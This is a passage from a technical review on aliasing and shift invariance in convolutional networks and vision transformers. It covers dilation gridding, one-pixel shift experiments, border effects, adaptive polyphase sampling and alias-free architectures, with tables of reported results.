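The advice to avoid common factors is still followed. *D3FNet* (2025), a network that traces roads in aerial images, replaced the rates 1, 2, 4, 8 of an earlier design with 1, 3, 5, 9 on the grounds that shared factors cause gridding. With a three-weight kernel, however, the old rates reach every position within 15 pixels, because the layer of rate 1 mixes the subgrids. Their coverage is uneven, with one to five paths from each position. The new rates give exactly three paths from every position within 8 pixels and fewer further out, which agrees with the smoother coverage in the diagrams *D3FNet* used to justify the change.

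Some recent results attributed to gridding may have other causes. *Depthwise-Dilated Convolutional Adapters for Medical Object Tracking and Segmentation* (2025) found that dilation rates 1 and 3 together worked better than 1 and 2 or 1 and 4, and that adding further rates could reduce performance, which it attributes to the grid effect. But the overlap scores were 0.93 ± 0.04 for rates 1 and 3 and 0.92 ± 0.05 for rates 1 and 2, so the evidence for any ranking is weak.

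In *SpineContextResUNet* (2026), which segments CT scans of the spine, parallel layers with rates 1, 2, 4, 8 did better than layers with rates 1, 4, 8, 16. The feature map at that point measures only 16 × 16 × 8 voxels, so a kernel with three weights per direction and a rate of 16 always has its outer weights off the edge, where they read only zeros, and it acts as a 1 × 1 × 1 convolution. This problem comes from the size of the map rather than from frequency. In *FoR-Net* (2026), larger rates in a branch with 7 × 7 kernels consistently improved segmentation on Cityscapes, so there is no general penalty for high rates.

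*MindGrab for BrainChop* (2025) presents a network that separates the brain from the skull in scans, with dilation rates chosen by their frequency response. Its layers are arranged in blocks of five with rates such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. The paper describes a higher rate as a denser tiling of sensitivity bands, which matches the repeating copies in H(rω). *Frequency Dynamic Convolution for Dense Image Prediction* (2025) continues the frequency-adaptive approach without relying on dilation, by adjusting the kernels' frequency bands from place to place.

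### When dilated layers lose high frequencies

Dilated convolution keeps every subgrid of a map. If it kept only one, it would be equivalent to shrinking the map and enlarging it again, which would destroy fine detail. *InfoScale* (2025), which presents a method for generating images at sizes that a model did not see in training, makes the strongest version of the common claim by treating the two as equivalent.

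Combining dilation with a stride can lose information. A layer with a dilation rate of 2 and a stride of 2 reads only the even positions, however many channels it has. In the two-channel derivation, each filter then has the same response at both merging frequencies, so the determinant D is zero everywhere.

A network can also fail to use information that its dilated layers preserve. Suppose a one-dimensional network consists only of layers with rate 2 and a final average over all positions. The waves cos(0.1πn) and cos(0.9πn) are identical on the even subgrid and differ only in sign on the odd one. Both have a frequency of 0.2π there, so changing the sign is the same as shifting the wave by five positions on that subgrid. The network's outputs for the odd subgrid shift by the same amount, and the final average is the same for both waves, although no layer aliased one onto the other. An ordinary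 layer at the start would prevent this, because it can respond differently to the two waves.

Real segmentation networks have such layers. In DeepLabv2, the early stages of ResNet-101 mix neighbouring pixels before the first dilated layer, so each subgrid already contains information about the pixels between its own. This may be why smoothing the dilated layers usually added less than one point of overlap. Gridding still harms localisation and segmentation more than classification, because grids in the final map directly affect where the network places an object's boundary.

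Dilating the kernels of an already trained network is a different case. *FouriScale* (2024) does this to make an image generator produce larger pictures than those it trained on. Dilation greatly reduced the repeated patterns that otherwise appear, but errors remained in details such as a horse's legs. *FouriScale* therefore removes the frequencies above the smaller grid's Nyquist limit before the dilated convolution, so that each subgrid is a small picture free of aliasing, like those the network trained on. *InfoScale* instead restores high frequencies, taking them from the model's previous step. Both corrections make sense for kernels that learned to handle detail at a spacing of one pixel. Training never adjusted how these weights respond to fine detail at a wider spacing, so detail can degrade even though the convolution itself discards nothing.

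## Tests with shifted images

Channels that together preserve every detail of an image can all change when the image moves by one pixel. Suppose a layer with a stride of 2 has two channels, one holding the even positions of a row x and the other holding the odd positions. If the row moves one pixel to the left, the even channel holds x[1], x[3], x[5], which were in the odd channel before. The odd channel holds x[2], x[4], x[6], which were in the even channel, one position further along. The two channels still determine the row exactly, but the next layer applies different fixed weights to each channel, so its output generally changes.

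The Haar pair, which averages two neighbouring pixels in one channel and halves their difference in the other, gives a small numeric example. The row below contains a bright bar three pixels wide and wraps round at the end.

| | Original row | Row moved one pixel left |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Averaging channel, stride 2 | 0, 4, 2, 0 | 2, 4, 0, 0 |
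| Difference channel, stride 2 | 0, 0, 2, 0 | −2, 0, 0, 0 |
| Difference channel after ReLU | 0, 0, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Mean of the difference channel after ReLU | 0.5 | 0 |

Adding and subtracting the two channels before the ReLU recovers every pixel in both the original and shifted rows. But the shift lowers the mean of the rectified difference channel, which a classifier might use as a sign of a bright-to-dark edge, from 0.5 to 0. The stride keeps the bar's right edge in the original row and its left edge in the shifted one, and the ReLU removes the left edge's negative response. A third channel with the negated filter would go from 0 to 0.5, so the class scores would stay the same only if the final layer gave it and the difference channel equal weight.

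### When averaging over positions gives invariance

Many CNNs end with global average pooling, which replaces each channel's final map with its mean. Let R be the spectrum of a rectified map before subsampling by two. By the folding formula, the kept values sum to ½[R(0) + R(π)]. A one-pixel shift leaves R(0) unchanged and reverses the sign of R(π), so the sum becomes ½[R(0) − R(π)]. In the example, R(0) and R(π) both equal 2, so the sum drops from 2 to 0. The shift leaves the mean unchanged only if the map has no component at π, the frequency that folds onto zero.

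Azulay and Weiss (2018) proved in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that global average pooling is invariant to any shift if the feature map has no frequencies above the Nyquist frequency. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because only the components that alias to zero frequency affect the mean.

Their argument extends to a whole network, because the final map of a strided network is a subsampled copy of the final map of its dilated counterpart. For a total stride of 32, the dilated network's map must therefore contain none of the 1,023 two-dimensional frequencies that subsampling folds onto zero, apart from effects at the image's borders.

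Blurring before each stride does not guarantee this, because later layers can create new high frequencies. In another of Azulay and Weiss's examples, a filter with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 blurs a single bright pixel. Subsampling by two leaves 4, 4 or 1, 6, 1, depending on the pixel's position. Both add up to 8, so the average is invariant at this point. If the next layer subtracts 5 and applies ReLU, the sums become 0 and 1. (The paper prints 0 and 6, which is the result if values above 5 pass through unchanged.)

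After a stride of 2, a one-pixel shift of the image moves the feature map by half a position, so every later layer must handle fractional shifts too. *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) examines this problem in normalisation layers and explains that a layer equivariant to whole-pixel shifts is equivariant to all translations if and only if it does not alias.

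### One-pixel shifts in six networks

The designers of early CNNs expected invariance. Azulay and Weiss quote Kunihiko Fukushima, who wrote in the 1980s that shifting a pattern did not affect the final response of his neocognitron, a forerunner of the CNN. To test modern networks, they took 1,000 random ImageNet photographs and six pretrained networks from the software libraries Keras and PyTorch. They made a one-pixel change to each image in one of four ways:

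- They cut a random square out of the photograph, resized it to 224 × 224 and then moved the square diagonally by one pixel.
- They shrank the photograph to 100 pixels on its shorter side, placed it on a black 224 × 224 background and moved it by one pixel.
- They did the same but filled the background with colours from the nearby parts of the photograph.
- They kept the small photograph in place and enlarged it by one pixel.

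The table gives the share of images whose predicted class changed under two of these procedures.

| Network | Moved crop | Moved photograph on black |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, Keras | 5% | 11% |
| VGG16, PyTorch | 6.2% | 18% |
| ResNet-50, Keras | 14% | 29% |
| ResNet-50, PyTorch | 6.1% | 20% |
| DenseNet-121, PyTorch | 6.8% | 19% |

The Keras version of ResNet-50 puts the strides of the main path in 1 × 1 convolutions, which cannot blur, while the PyTorch version puts them in 3 × 3 convolutions. The Keras version was less stable under both procedures, as we would expect if the 3 × 3 filters reduce aliasing or keep merged frequencies separable. But the two versions were also trained differently, which could explain the gap.

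Azulay and Weiss also trained classifiers on the output of intermediate layers. When the classifiers used early layers, a one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5% of predictions, and this share rose with depth. The most direct evidence that subsampling is responsible comes from two small CNNs trained on CIFAR-10, one with subsampling and one without. Both reached an accuracy of about 80%, but only the network without subsampling was perfectly invariant to shifts. It stayed invariant for photographs shrunk onto a black background, although its training set contained no photographs at those sizes.

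### Why shifted training images help only partly

ImageNet networks are trained on randomly placed crops, so the training set effectively includes many shifted copies of each photograph. Azulay and Weiss argue that these crops teach invariance to shifts only for images that resemble the training set, because the training objective does not reward stable predictions for other images.

ImageNet's photographs are framed similarly. Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes in photographs of Tibetan terriers and found that almost all the pictures were centred close-ups of the dog's face. A network can fit such pictures by learning invariance over a narrow range of positions and sizes.

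Their measurements support this explanation. When they placed photographs of about 220 pixels on the background, close to the size used in training, a one-pixel change altered roughly 10% of predictions. At about 100 pixels, it altered roughly 30% for the more recent networks. They also used ResNet-50's features to score each image by its similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. Predictions almost never changed for the most typical images but changed nearly 30% of the time for the least typical, even though all of these images were ordinary crops.

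Unusual images also tend to receive less confident predictions, which a small disturbance can easily reverse. Low confidence can't be the whole explanation, because the average change in the top class's probability also rose for unusual images. Blurring did not remove the pattern. In networks with Zhang's five-weight blur, a one-pixel shift still changed up to 20% of predictions for the least typical crops.

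A network can learn to be more stable under shifts without fixed filters. In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) gave a ResNet-18 two crops of each training image and penalised differences between their averaged features. On CIFAR-100, shift consistency rose from 70.1% to 85.6%, compared with 78.2% for blurring, at about the same accuracy. The gain was much smaller on the larger ImageNet dataset, where consistency rose from 89.5% to 90.2%, slightly less than with blurring (90.5%).

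### Newer networks and realistic shifts

Many tests use cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image reappear on the other. But when a camera turns slightly, some of the scene leaves the frame and new content enters. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) imitated this by moving a 224 × 224 crop within a 256 × 256 photograph. It used 1,000 ImageNet images in which the object was inside every possible crop.

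The tests checked whether the predicted class changed, both for a random shift and for the worst shift an adversary could choose. They also checked whether a shift changed which of 1,300 images of the same class was most similar to the input, as measured by each network's features. The table gives the results for one-pixel shifts.

| Network | Accuracy | Class changes, random shift | Class changes, worst shift | Most similar image changes, worst shift |
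|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 5.5% | 13.6% | 53.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.3% | 3.9% | 10.2% | 40.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 2.1% | 5.7% | 34.4% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3% | 5.6% | 14.6% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 2.4% | 6.6% | 37.6% |
| AFC | 74.9% | 1.0% | 2.7% | 10.2% |

OpenCLIP learned from two billion pairs of images and captions, and DINOv2 is a transformer trained on a very large image collection without labels. Neither was consistently more stable than ConvNeXt-L, so large training sets did not solve the problem. (OpenCLIP's accuracy comes from a nearest-neighbour classifier and is not comparable with the others.)

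The paper's abstract reports that a one-pixel shift significantly changes the representation of about 40% of images. This figure refers to the last column, which is a much stricter test than the predicted class because several of the 1,300 images may be almost equally similar, and a tiny change can reorder them.

AFC is an alias-free version of ConvNeXt-T that is exactly invariant to cyclic shifts. Comparing the two networks gives a rough estimate of how much of the instability comes from aliasing. Class changes fell by about three quarters for random one-pixel shifts, from 3.9% to 1.0%, but only by about half for shifts of up to nine pixels, from 7.2% to 3.4%. Because of AFC's invariance, its remaining changes must come from content entering and leaving the frame. The other networks probably have some instability of this kind too.

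Shifman and Weiss also made existing networks more stable without retraining them. Their method scores every 140 × 140 crop of the input with a fixed function and passes only the highest-scoring crop to the network. When the image moves slightly, the same crop usually wins, so the network receives exactly the same pixels. If the winner is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance that it stays the same for all shifts of up to Δ pixels is at least

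((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²,

where n and k are the widths of the image and the crop. For n = 224, k = 140 and Δ = 1 this is 91%. With DINOv2, the method reduced changes in the most similar image under the worst shift from 37.6% to about 5%, and accuracy fell by less than two points. The network aliases as much as before, but it aliases each image in the same way wherever the image moves.

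### A periodic pattern in VGG

In standard VGG networks, the first fully connected layer has separate weights for every position in the final feature map, so the networks can be sensitive to shifts even without aliasing. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, tested how much this sensitivity falls when global average pooling, which averages over positions, replaces these layers.

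One study kept VGG-16's pretrained convolutions, trained new final layers on 160 ImageNet classes, and shifted the test images by up to 50 pixels in each direction. Each shifted image was cut from tiled copies of the original, which makes the shift cyclic and avoids black borders. Averaged over all shifts, the version with fully connected layers lost 9 points of accuracy relative to centred images. A version with a single global average lost 6 points, and one that averaged the maps after every pooling layer lost 5. The single average also reduced the trainable weights from 5.2 million to 82,080 while raising mean accuracy from 64% to 66.4%.

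The improvement was much greater on the handwritten digits of MNIST. With fully connected layers, accuracy could fall by up to 100 points when the digit moved, while the version with averages after every pooling layer lost at most about 4 points at a resolution of 128 × 128. The remaining loss formed regular bands. In a simpler network with one pooling size (2, 3 or 4 pixels), accuracy peaked when the shift was a multiple of that size and dropped in between.

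The folding formula predicts this pattern. At stride 2 the mean alternates between ½[R(0) + R(π)] and ½[R(0) − R(π)], and at stride r it repeats every r pixels. The averaged network has no fully connected layers before the average, so they would not produce the pattern there. On ImageNet, some of the remaining loss may instead occur because a cyclic shift of up to 50 pixels can cut an object in two.

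### Vision transformers

The first layer of a vision transformer turns each patch, often 16 × 16 pixels, into a list of numbers. *Alias-Free ViT* points out that this is a convolution whose kernel width and stride both equal the patch width. A stride of 16 merges 256 frequencies in each of three colours, which makes 768 unknowns. The widely used ViT-Base has 768 channels, so its first layer can in principle preserve the whole image. Shifting the image by one pixel still changes the contents of every patch.

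The two standard XCiT transformers that the paper modifies were sensitive to such shifts. XCiT-Small, which has convolutional layers as well as attention, kept its predicted class in 91.4% of tests with random cyclic shifts. When an adversary could choose any whole-pixel shift of up to six pixels in each direction, its accuracy fell from 82.0% to 70.9%, and that of the smaller XCiT-Nano fell from 70.4% to 50.9%. In a test with moving crops, a plain ViT-Base lost more accuracy than XCiT-Small or two other hybrid designs, but it was more robust than all three to shifts of a fraction of a pixel.

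Transformers are also sensitive to shifts for a reason unrelated to aliasing. Most add a position embedding to each patch, a set of numbers that depends on the patch's place in the image. Bruintjes and van Gemert (2025), in *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers*, note that shifting an image by a whole patch width leaves the patches identical and changes only their positions. Such a shift therefore tests the effect of position separately from that of aliasing.

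*What DINO saw* (2026) shifts photographs cyclically, computes DINOv2's features, shifts the features back and uses a simple trained classifier to label each region. The overlap with the correct regions was 0.762 without a shift and 0.760 with one. Features can be shifted back exactly only when the image moves by whole patches, so this result mainly shows that the classifier hardly depended on position. According to the paper, this dependence should be greater when the classifier has little training data.

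### Borders and padding

CNNs can also detect position, even without position embeddings. A filter near the edge of an image extends beyond the available pixels, and most networks fill the gap with zeros. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that a network can use these zeros to tell where an object is. They trained a network with one 5 × 5 filter, a ReLU and global max pooling to tell whether an image patch was in the top left or bottom right corner. It did this with perfect accuracy, and it could not have used aliasing from subsampling because it had no stride.

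A filter whose only non-zero weight is in one corner moves the image diagonally by two pixels, so a bright pixel in one corner of the image falls outside the output while one in the opposite corner remains. The global maximum of the output is then zero for the first pixel and positive for the second. In deep networks, this border effect can reach far into the image because each layer passes it further inwards. In a similar test, ResNet-18 could still tell the two positions apart with 128 pixels of black border around them.

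Padding the image widely enough for every filter weight to pass over every pixel removes this cue. Kayhan and van Gemert tested this padding with and without Zhang's three-weight blur, in networks trained on 200 ImageNet classes. The table gives the shift consistency for random diagonal shifts of up to 64 pixels.

| Network | Standard | Wider padding | Blur | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 86.4% | 88.4% | 88.3% | 90.0% |
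| ResNet-34 | 87.6% | 90.1% | 89.2% | 91.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 90.2% | 91.4% | 91.7% | 92.8% |
| ResNet-101 | 90.8% | 91.7% | 92.4% | 92.9% |

In every network, the gain from using padding and blurring together was at least 82% of the sum of their separate gains. If they addressed the same problem, we would expect the second change to add much less. The results suggest that border effects and aliasing are largely separate causes of instability, and of similar size in these networks.

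Islam and colleagues showed that global average pooling does not erase the position information that borders provide. They placed a small photograph in one cell of a grid and trained a ResNet-18 to identify the cell from its averaged channels, which it did with perfect accuracy on grids of up to 7 × 7 cells. Shuffling the order of the averaged channels reduced accuracy to 21.4% on the largest grid, because different channels encoded different positions. If the cells were 32 pixels wide, like the photographs, moving a photograph between cells would shift it by a multiple of ResNet-18's total stride, so aliasing could not have revealed its position. Because the network was trained to identify position, the result does not show how strongly ordinary classifiers use this information.

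A network without subsampling can also change its prediction when content crosses the border. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) tested a small CIFAR-10 network with a stride of 1 throughout and a global average at the end. When one-pixel shifts pushed part of the image out of the frame and zeros filled the gap, the network predicted the same class in only 85% of tests. Most failures occurred with diagonal shifts, which replace 63 of the 1,024 pixels, compared with 32 for a horizontal or vertical shift. The network had only two convolutional layers and five epochs of training, so many of its predictions were probably near a decision boundary. The stride-free network of Azulay and Weiss was perfectly stable when the photograph moved within a black background without leaving the frame.

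### When position is part of the answer

Photographers tend to centre their subject, and in some datasets the correct label depends on position. In SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the correct label is the middle digit, even when its neighbours are visible. Satellite images in EuroSAT have no preferred position. Bruintjes and van Gemert estimated how much each transformer's predictions depended on its position embeddings by shuffling the embeddings among patches. Dependence was high on SVHN, low on EuroSAT and in between on three datasets of ordinary photographs.

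On EuroSAT, removing the position embeddings and training with shifted images raised accuracy from 90.7% to 92.4%. On SVHN, accuracy rose from 90.9% to 94.8% after keeping the embeddings, training without shifted images and adding a class token, an extra element that collects information for the prediction. Shift consistency can therefore be misleading on a dataset like SVHN, where moving the image by the width of a digit puts a different digit in the middle and changes the correct answer.

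## Theory and tests of invariance without blurring

A network can become stable under shifts while losing less detail than it would by blurring. It can convert fine detail into slowly varying values before subsampling, or it can let the detail alias but ensure that it aliases the same way however the image is shifted.

### A complex companion for a striped filter

The oriented filters in a network's first layer respond to stripes, and their response oscillates as the stripes move. With stripes of frequency π/2, a one-pixel shift can reduce the response at a given position from full strength to zero, even though the stripes are as strong as before.

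Leterme, Polisano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Shift Invariance of Max Pooling Feature Maps*, separate the strength of the stripes from their position. The spectrum of a striped filter V has two bright spots, at a frequency ξ and at its opposite −ξ. They define a companion filter W by

Ŵ(ω) = (1 + sgn ω₁) V̂(ω),

where ω₁ is the horizontal frequency and the hats mark Fourier transforms. This doubles one spot and removes the other. W has complex values. Its real part is V, and its imaginary part is roughly V with the stripes moved by a quarter of a wavelength. The response of W at position x can be written A(x)e^{iη(x)}, where the modulus A is the strength of the stripes near x and the phase η gives their position. The response of V is A cos η. When the image moves, η changes quickly but A changes slowly. In the example above, the real response drops from 1 to 0 while the modulus stays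 at 1.

How slowly A changes depends on the range of frequencies that W passes. Suppose W passes only a square of width κ centred on ξ. Multiplying W's response by a complex wave of frequency −ξ recentres this square on zero and leaves the modulus unchanged. The modulus therefore behaves like that of a signal with no frequency above κ/2, however fine the stripes are.

Leterme and colleagues turn this into a theorem. If κ ≤ 2π/m, where m is the subsampling factor, and the image moves by u = (u₁, u₂) with |u₁| + |u₂| ≤ π/κ, the subsampled modulus map changes by at most

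κ(|u₁| + |u₂|)/2

relative to its norm, the square root of its summed squares. The norm itself doesn't change at all. The theorem also covers shifts by a fraction of a pixel. The condition on κ comes from the sampling theorem, since a single band of width 2π/m fits on the coarser grid wherever it starts. V has two such bands, which can fold onto each other.

The bound is loose. For a total stride of 4 and the widest band the theorem allows, κ = π/2, it permits a change of 79% after a one-pixel shift. It tightens only for filters that respond to a narrower range of frequencies.

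### Max pooling as an approximate modulus

Ordinary CNNs have no complex filters, but max pooling can do a similar job. Close to x, the response of V is about A(x) cos(ξ·h − η(x)), where h is the distance from x. If the pooling window contains a point where the cosine is 1, and A hardly changes across the window, the maximum is about A(x). For a window that extends a distance r each way, this requires

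π/|ξ| ≤ r ≪ 2π/κ.

The window must extend at least half a wavelength in each direction but stay small compared with the distance over which the envelope A varies. The idea comes from Waldspurger's doctoral thesis, which treats continuous images.

A real pooling layer reads only nine values, spaced m pixels apart, where m is now the stride of the convolution before it. These values sample the stripes at the nine phases mξ·k, where each component of k is −1, 0 or 1. One of the phases always falls near a peak if they are spread evenly around the circle, but the window may miss the peak completely if they coincide. The table gives the resulting error for ResNet, where m = 2, assuming all stripe positions are equally likely.

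| Filter frequency (horizontal, vertical) | Phases that the window samples | Typical error relative to the modulus |
|---|---|---|
| (π/9, π/3) | Nine, evenly spaced | 3% |
| (π/3, 0) | Three, evenly spaced | 23% |
| (π/2, 0) or (π/2, π/2) | Two, opposite | 48% |
| (π, 0) | One | 122% |

The last error exceeds 100% because the maximum of nine equal values can be negative. AlexNet's first stride is 4, so the nine phases already coincide at a frequency of π/2.

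With γ for the error in the table, Leterme and colleagues bound the expected change of the max-pooled map by

2(1 + β(mκ)) γ(mξ) + κ(|u₁| + |u₂|)/2,

measured against the norm of the modulus map and provided that κ ≤ π/m. The function β allows for changes in the envelope across the window. Its existence is a conjecture, and both of the paper's theorems about max pooling assume it.

The conjecture is stated for every image, and in that form it is false. One counterexample uses a ResNet filter of frequency (π/2, 0) and an image of vertical stripes whose peaks fall on the centre of every pooling window but whose contrast varies from top to bottom. No window misses a peak, so the conjectured bound on the difference between the maximum and the modulus is zero. The two still differ, because the maximum comes from a neighbouring row where the stripe has higher contrast. A similar bound may still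 hold on average over images, which is all the theorems need.

The experiments support the prediction without relying on the conjecture. Leterme and colleagues applied a dual-tree complex wavelet packet transform to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images in greyscale. This transform is a fixed bank of complex filters that divides the frequency range into equal squares. The maximum and the modulus differed most at the frequencies where the calculation predicts problems. When the image moved one pixel sideways, the max-pooled maps were unstable at those same frequencies, while the modulus maps hardly changed for any filter. Filters with stripes parallel to the movement gave stable outputs with either operation.

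Trained filters fit the theory less well. Only 26 of the 64 first-layer filters in AlexNet and 22 of the 64 in ResNet-34 counted as oriented band-pass filters. On average, the widest square that the theorem allows contained 67% of their energy in AlexNet and 76% in ResNet-34.

### Replacing the maximum with the modulus

If max pooling approximates a modulus, a network could compute the modulus directly and avoid the errors at frequencies where the approximation fails. Leterme, Polisano and colleagues did this in the first layer in *From CNNs to Shift-Invariant Twin Models Based on Complex Wavelets* (2022). They built 32 of AlexNet's 64 first-layer channels and 24 of ResNet-34's from wavelet filters and let training determine the others. In the wavelet channels, they replaced max pooling with a complex convolution of twice the stride, followed by a modulus.

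The table gives the ImageNet error and the flip rate, which measures how often the predicted class changes when the image moves by one to eight pixels. The flip rate is relative to standard AlexNet, which scores 100. All versions have the wavelet channels.

| Version | AlexNet error | AlexNet flip rate | ResNet-34 error | ResNet-34 flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max pooling | 44.9% | 101.4 | 27.4% | 77.2 |
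| Modulus | 44.3% | 88.0 | 27.2% | 73.1 |
| Max pooling, with blurs | 44.3% | 63.1 | 26.7% | 65.2 |
| Modulus, with blurs elsewhere | 43.3% | 69.4 | 26.5% | 62.5 |

The modulus improved both measures, but blurring throughout the network reduced flips much more. This is unsurprising, because the modulus treats only some channels of one layer, and the later strides still alias. When the other channels and layers were blurred, the modulus made AlexNet a percentage point more accurate but less stable. Leterme and colleagues attribute this to the high-frequency detail that the modulus keeps and a blur removes. In ResNet-34, the modulus gave no gain over Zou and colleagues' adaptive blur, with an error of 26.1% with the modulus and 26.0% without it.

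For each channel it replaced, the modulus took half the computation of ordinary max pooling, because the larger stride produces smaller maps. Compared with ordinary pooling, a blur took four times as much computation in AlexNet and about the same amount in ResNet.

The modulus discards the phase, so an edge from bright to dark gives the same value as one from dark to bright. Max pooling already loses most of this information wherever it approximates the modulus well, which may be why the replacement did not reduce accuracy.

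### Choosing the subgrid by its contents

The remaining strides can keep their aliasing and still respond consistently to a shifted image, because a whole-pixel shift only exchanges the subgrids that a stride could keep. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) uses this fact in adaptive polyphase sampling, which keeps the subgrid with the largest norm over all channels.

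For example, the row 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0, 0 has 0, 4, 4, 0 at its even positions and 0, 4, 0, 0 at its odd ones, so the method keeps the even subgrid. If the row shifts one pixel left, wrapping round, the even positions hold 0, 4, 0, 0 and the odd ones hold 4, 4, 0, 0. The method then keeps the odd subgrid, which is the previous output shifted by one position. Convolutions and ReLUs preserve this shift and global average pooling removes it, so the network's output is exactly the same whatever its weights.

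This argument fails for a half-pixel shift, because interpolation creates values that neither subgrid contained. The wave cos(πn/2) has the values 1, 0, −1, 0, so its stronger subgrid is 1, −1. After a half-pixel shift, the wave has the values 0.71, −0.71, −0.71, 0.71. Both subgrids now have the same norm, and the positive value in each is 0.71 instead of 1, so the mean after ReLU falls by 29% whichever subgrid the method keeps.

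Chaman and Dokmanić trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet without shifted training images and tested it with cyclic shifts of up to 32 pixels.

| Downsampling in ResNet-18 | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stride | 64.88% | 80.39% |
| Three-weight blur | 66.96% | 86.54% |
| Adaptive sampling | 67.05% | 100% |
| Both | 67.43% | 99.996% |

The missing 0.004% is two of the 50,000 images, in each of which two subgrids had equal norms. Adaptive sampling matched the accuracy of blurring without removing high frequencies, which suggests that much of the gain from blurring in this setting came from stability. Combining the two gave a small further gain, which may come from reduced aliasing.

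Adaptive sampling also remained stable on unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-10 photographs turned upside down, the consistency of a ResNet-18 with a five-weight blur fell from 98.2% to 89.2%, while with adaptive sampling it stayed at 100%. Image borders reduced the advantage. With ordinary zero padding and randomly shifted crops, consistency was 95.12% with adaptive sampling, 95.13% with the five-weight blur and 96.25% with both.

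The 2026 paper on Gaussian-Hermite moments reports almost the same CIFAR-10 figures for its plain and blurred ResNets as the 2020 experiments, and 15 of the 16 match to the last digit. Its comparison therefore appears to repeat the 2020 results for the five-weight filter rather than provide new evidence about a three-weight one.

The subgrid with the largest norm is not necessarily the best one to keep for recognising objects. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) points out that a network that always outputs zero is also invariant, and proposes learning from data which subgrid to keep.

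Tasks that need a position for every output have a further problem. In the example, the first one-pixel shift moves the output by one position, but the second doesn't move it. *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (2021) shows that the distance the output moves depends on which subgrid the layer chose. A network that later enlarges its maps must therefore use that choice to put the values back in the right place.

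### Filtering around the non-linearity

To cover half-pixel shifts, a network also has to prevent aliasing at its non-linearities, since a ReLU after a stride can undo the invariance that a blur provides. Chaman and Dokmanić state that raising values to a whole-number power avoids this problem, which is true of squares but not of cubes. For example, the row cos(πn/3) has no frequencies above π/2, so a stride of 2 causes no aliasing. Its even positions repeat 1, −½, −½ and its odd positions repeat ½, −1, ½. The cubes of the first three add up to 0.75 and those of the second three to −0.75, because cubing creates a frequency too high for the smaller grid, and it folds onto the mean.

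In *Alias-Free Convnets*, Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023) solve this by interpolating the map onto a finer grid, which can represent higher frequencies, before applying the non-linearity. They then remove the high frequencies and return to the original grid. Karras and colleagues used this procedure in an image generator in 2021. With ReLU or GELU, it reduces aliasing but cannot eliminate it, because these functions create frequencies without an upper limit.

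A polynomial of degree d multiplies the highest frequency by at most d, so a grid (d + 1)/2 times as fine is enough to keep its aliases out of the frequencies the original grid can represent. For example, squaring a wave at 0.8π produces a constant and a wave at 1.6π, which aliases to 0.4π on the original grid. On a grid 1.5 times as fine, the original wave is at 0.53π and the new one is at 1.07π, which aliases to 0.93π. A low-pass filter that removes everything above 0.67π then leaves only the constant.

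The square of A cos η is A²/2 + (A²/2) cos 2η, and a low-pass filter leaves only the first term, which is half the squared envelope. This removes the stripes from the map but keeps a measure of their strength at low frequencies, much as the complex modulus does. A network can therefore blur before a stride and still use fine detail, provided a non-linearity comes before the blur.

Michaeli and colleagues added their changes one at a time to ConvNeXt-T, with cyclic padding throughout. Accuracy and consistency are for ImageNet.

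| Network | Accuracy | Consistency, whole pixels | Consistency, half pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 82.12% | 94.8% | 92.0% |
| + polynomial activations of degree 2 | 81.77% | 95.1% | 92.7% |
| + ideal low-pass filter before each stride | 78.99% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| + activation before the first stride | 81.51% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| + normalisation with one scale per layer | 80.66% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
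| + finer grid for the activations | 81.04% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt-T with adaptive sampling | 82.11% | 99.998% | 93.2% |

ConvNeXt has no non-linearity before its first stride, so the low-pass filter at first acted directly on the image and lowered accuracy by 2.8 points. Adding an activation before the filter recovered 2.5 points, as we would expect if it moved information about fine detail to lower frequencies. The normalisation had to change because ConvNeXt's usual method rescales each pixel separately, a non-linear step that also causes aliasing. Consistency reached 100% only after the last change, so every source of aliasing mattered.

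Adaptive sampling left ConvNeXt's accuracy unchanged and raised its half-pixel consistency by only 1.2 points. Michaeli and colleagues also measured the share of images that each network classified correctly after every shift in a set. For fractional shifts of up to one pixel, this share was 77.8% for the ordinary network, 76.3% with adaptive sampling and 81.0% for the alias-free network.

The alias-free network took 418 hours to train, compared with 84 for the original and 93 with adaptive sampling. Classifying an image took 9.16 milliseconds instead of 1.39. Michaeli and colleagues built their filters from general-purpose Fourier transforms, and they expect more specialised code to reduce the difference.

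### Alias-free UNets and transformers

Polynomials have worked less well outside ConvNeXt. *UNet-AF* tested them in a network for deblurring photographs. The network's output scored 26.3 decibels for restoration quality and the blurred photographs scored 26.2, so the network had learned almost nothing. With GELU on a grid twice as fine, it scored 32.2.

In the same experiments, a single aliasing layer can greatly reduce equivariance. The paper measures equivariance in decibels, where an increase of 20 means a tenfold smaller error. The starting network scored 38.2. Changes to the normalisation, padding, activations and enlarging steps raised this to 46.3, and replacing max pooling with a filtered stride raised it to 81.6. Undoing any one of these changes in the finished network lowered the score to between 40 and 54.

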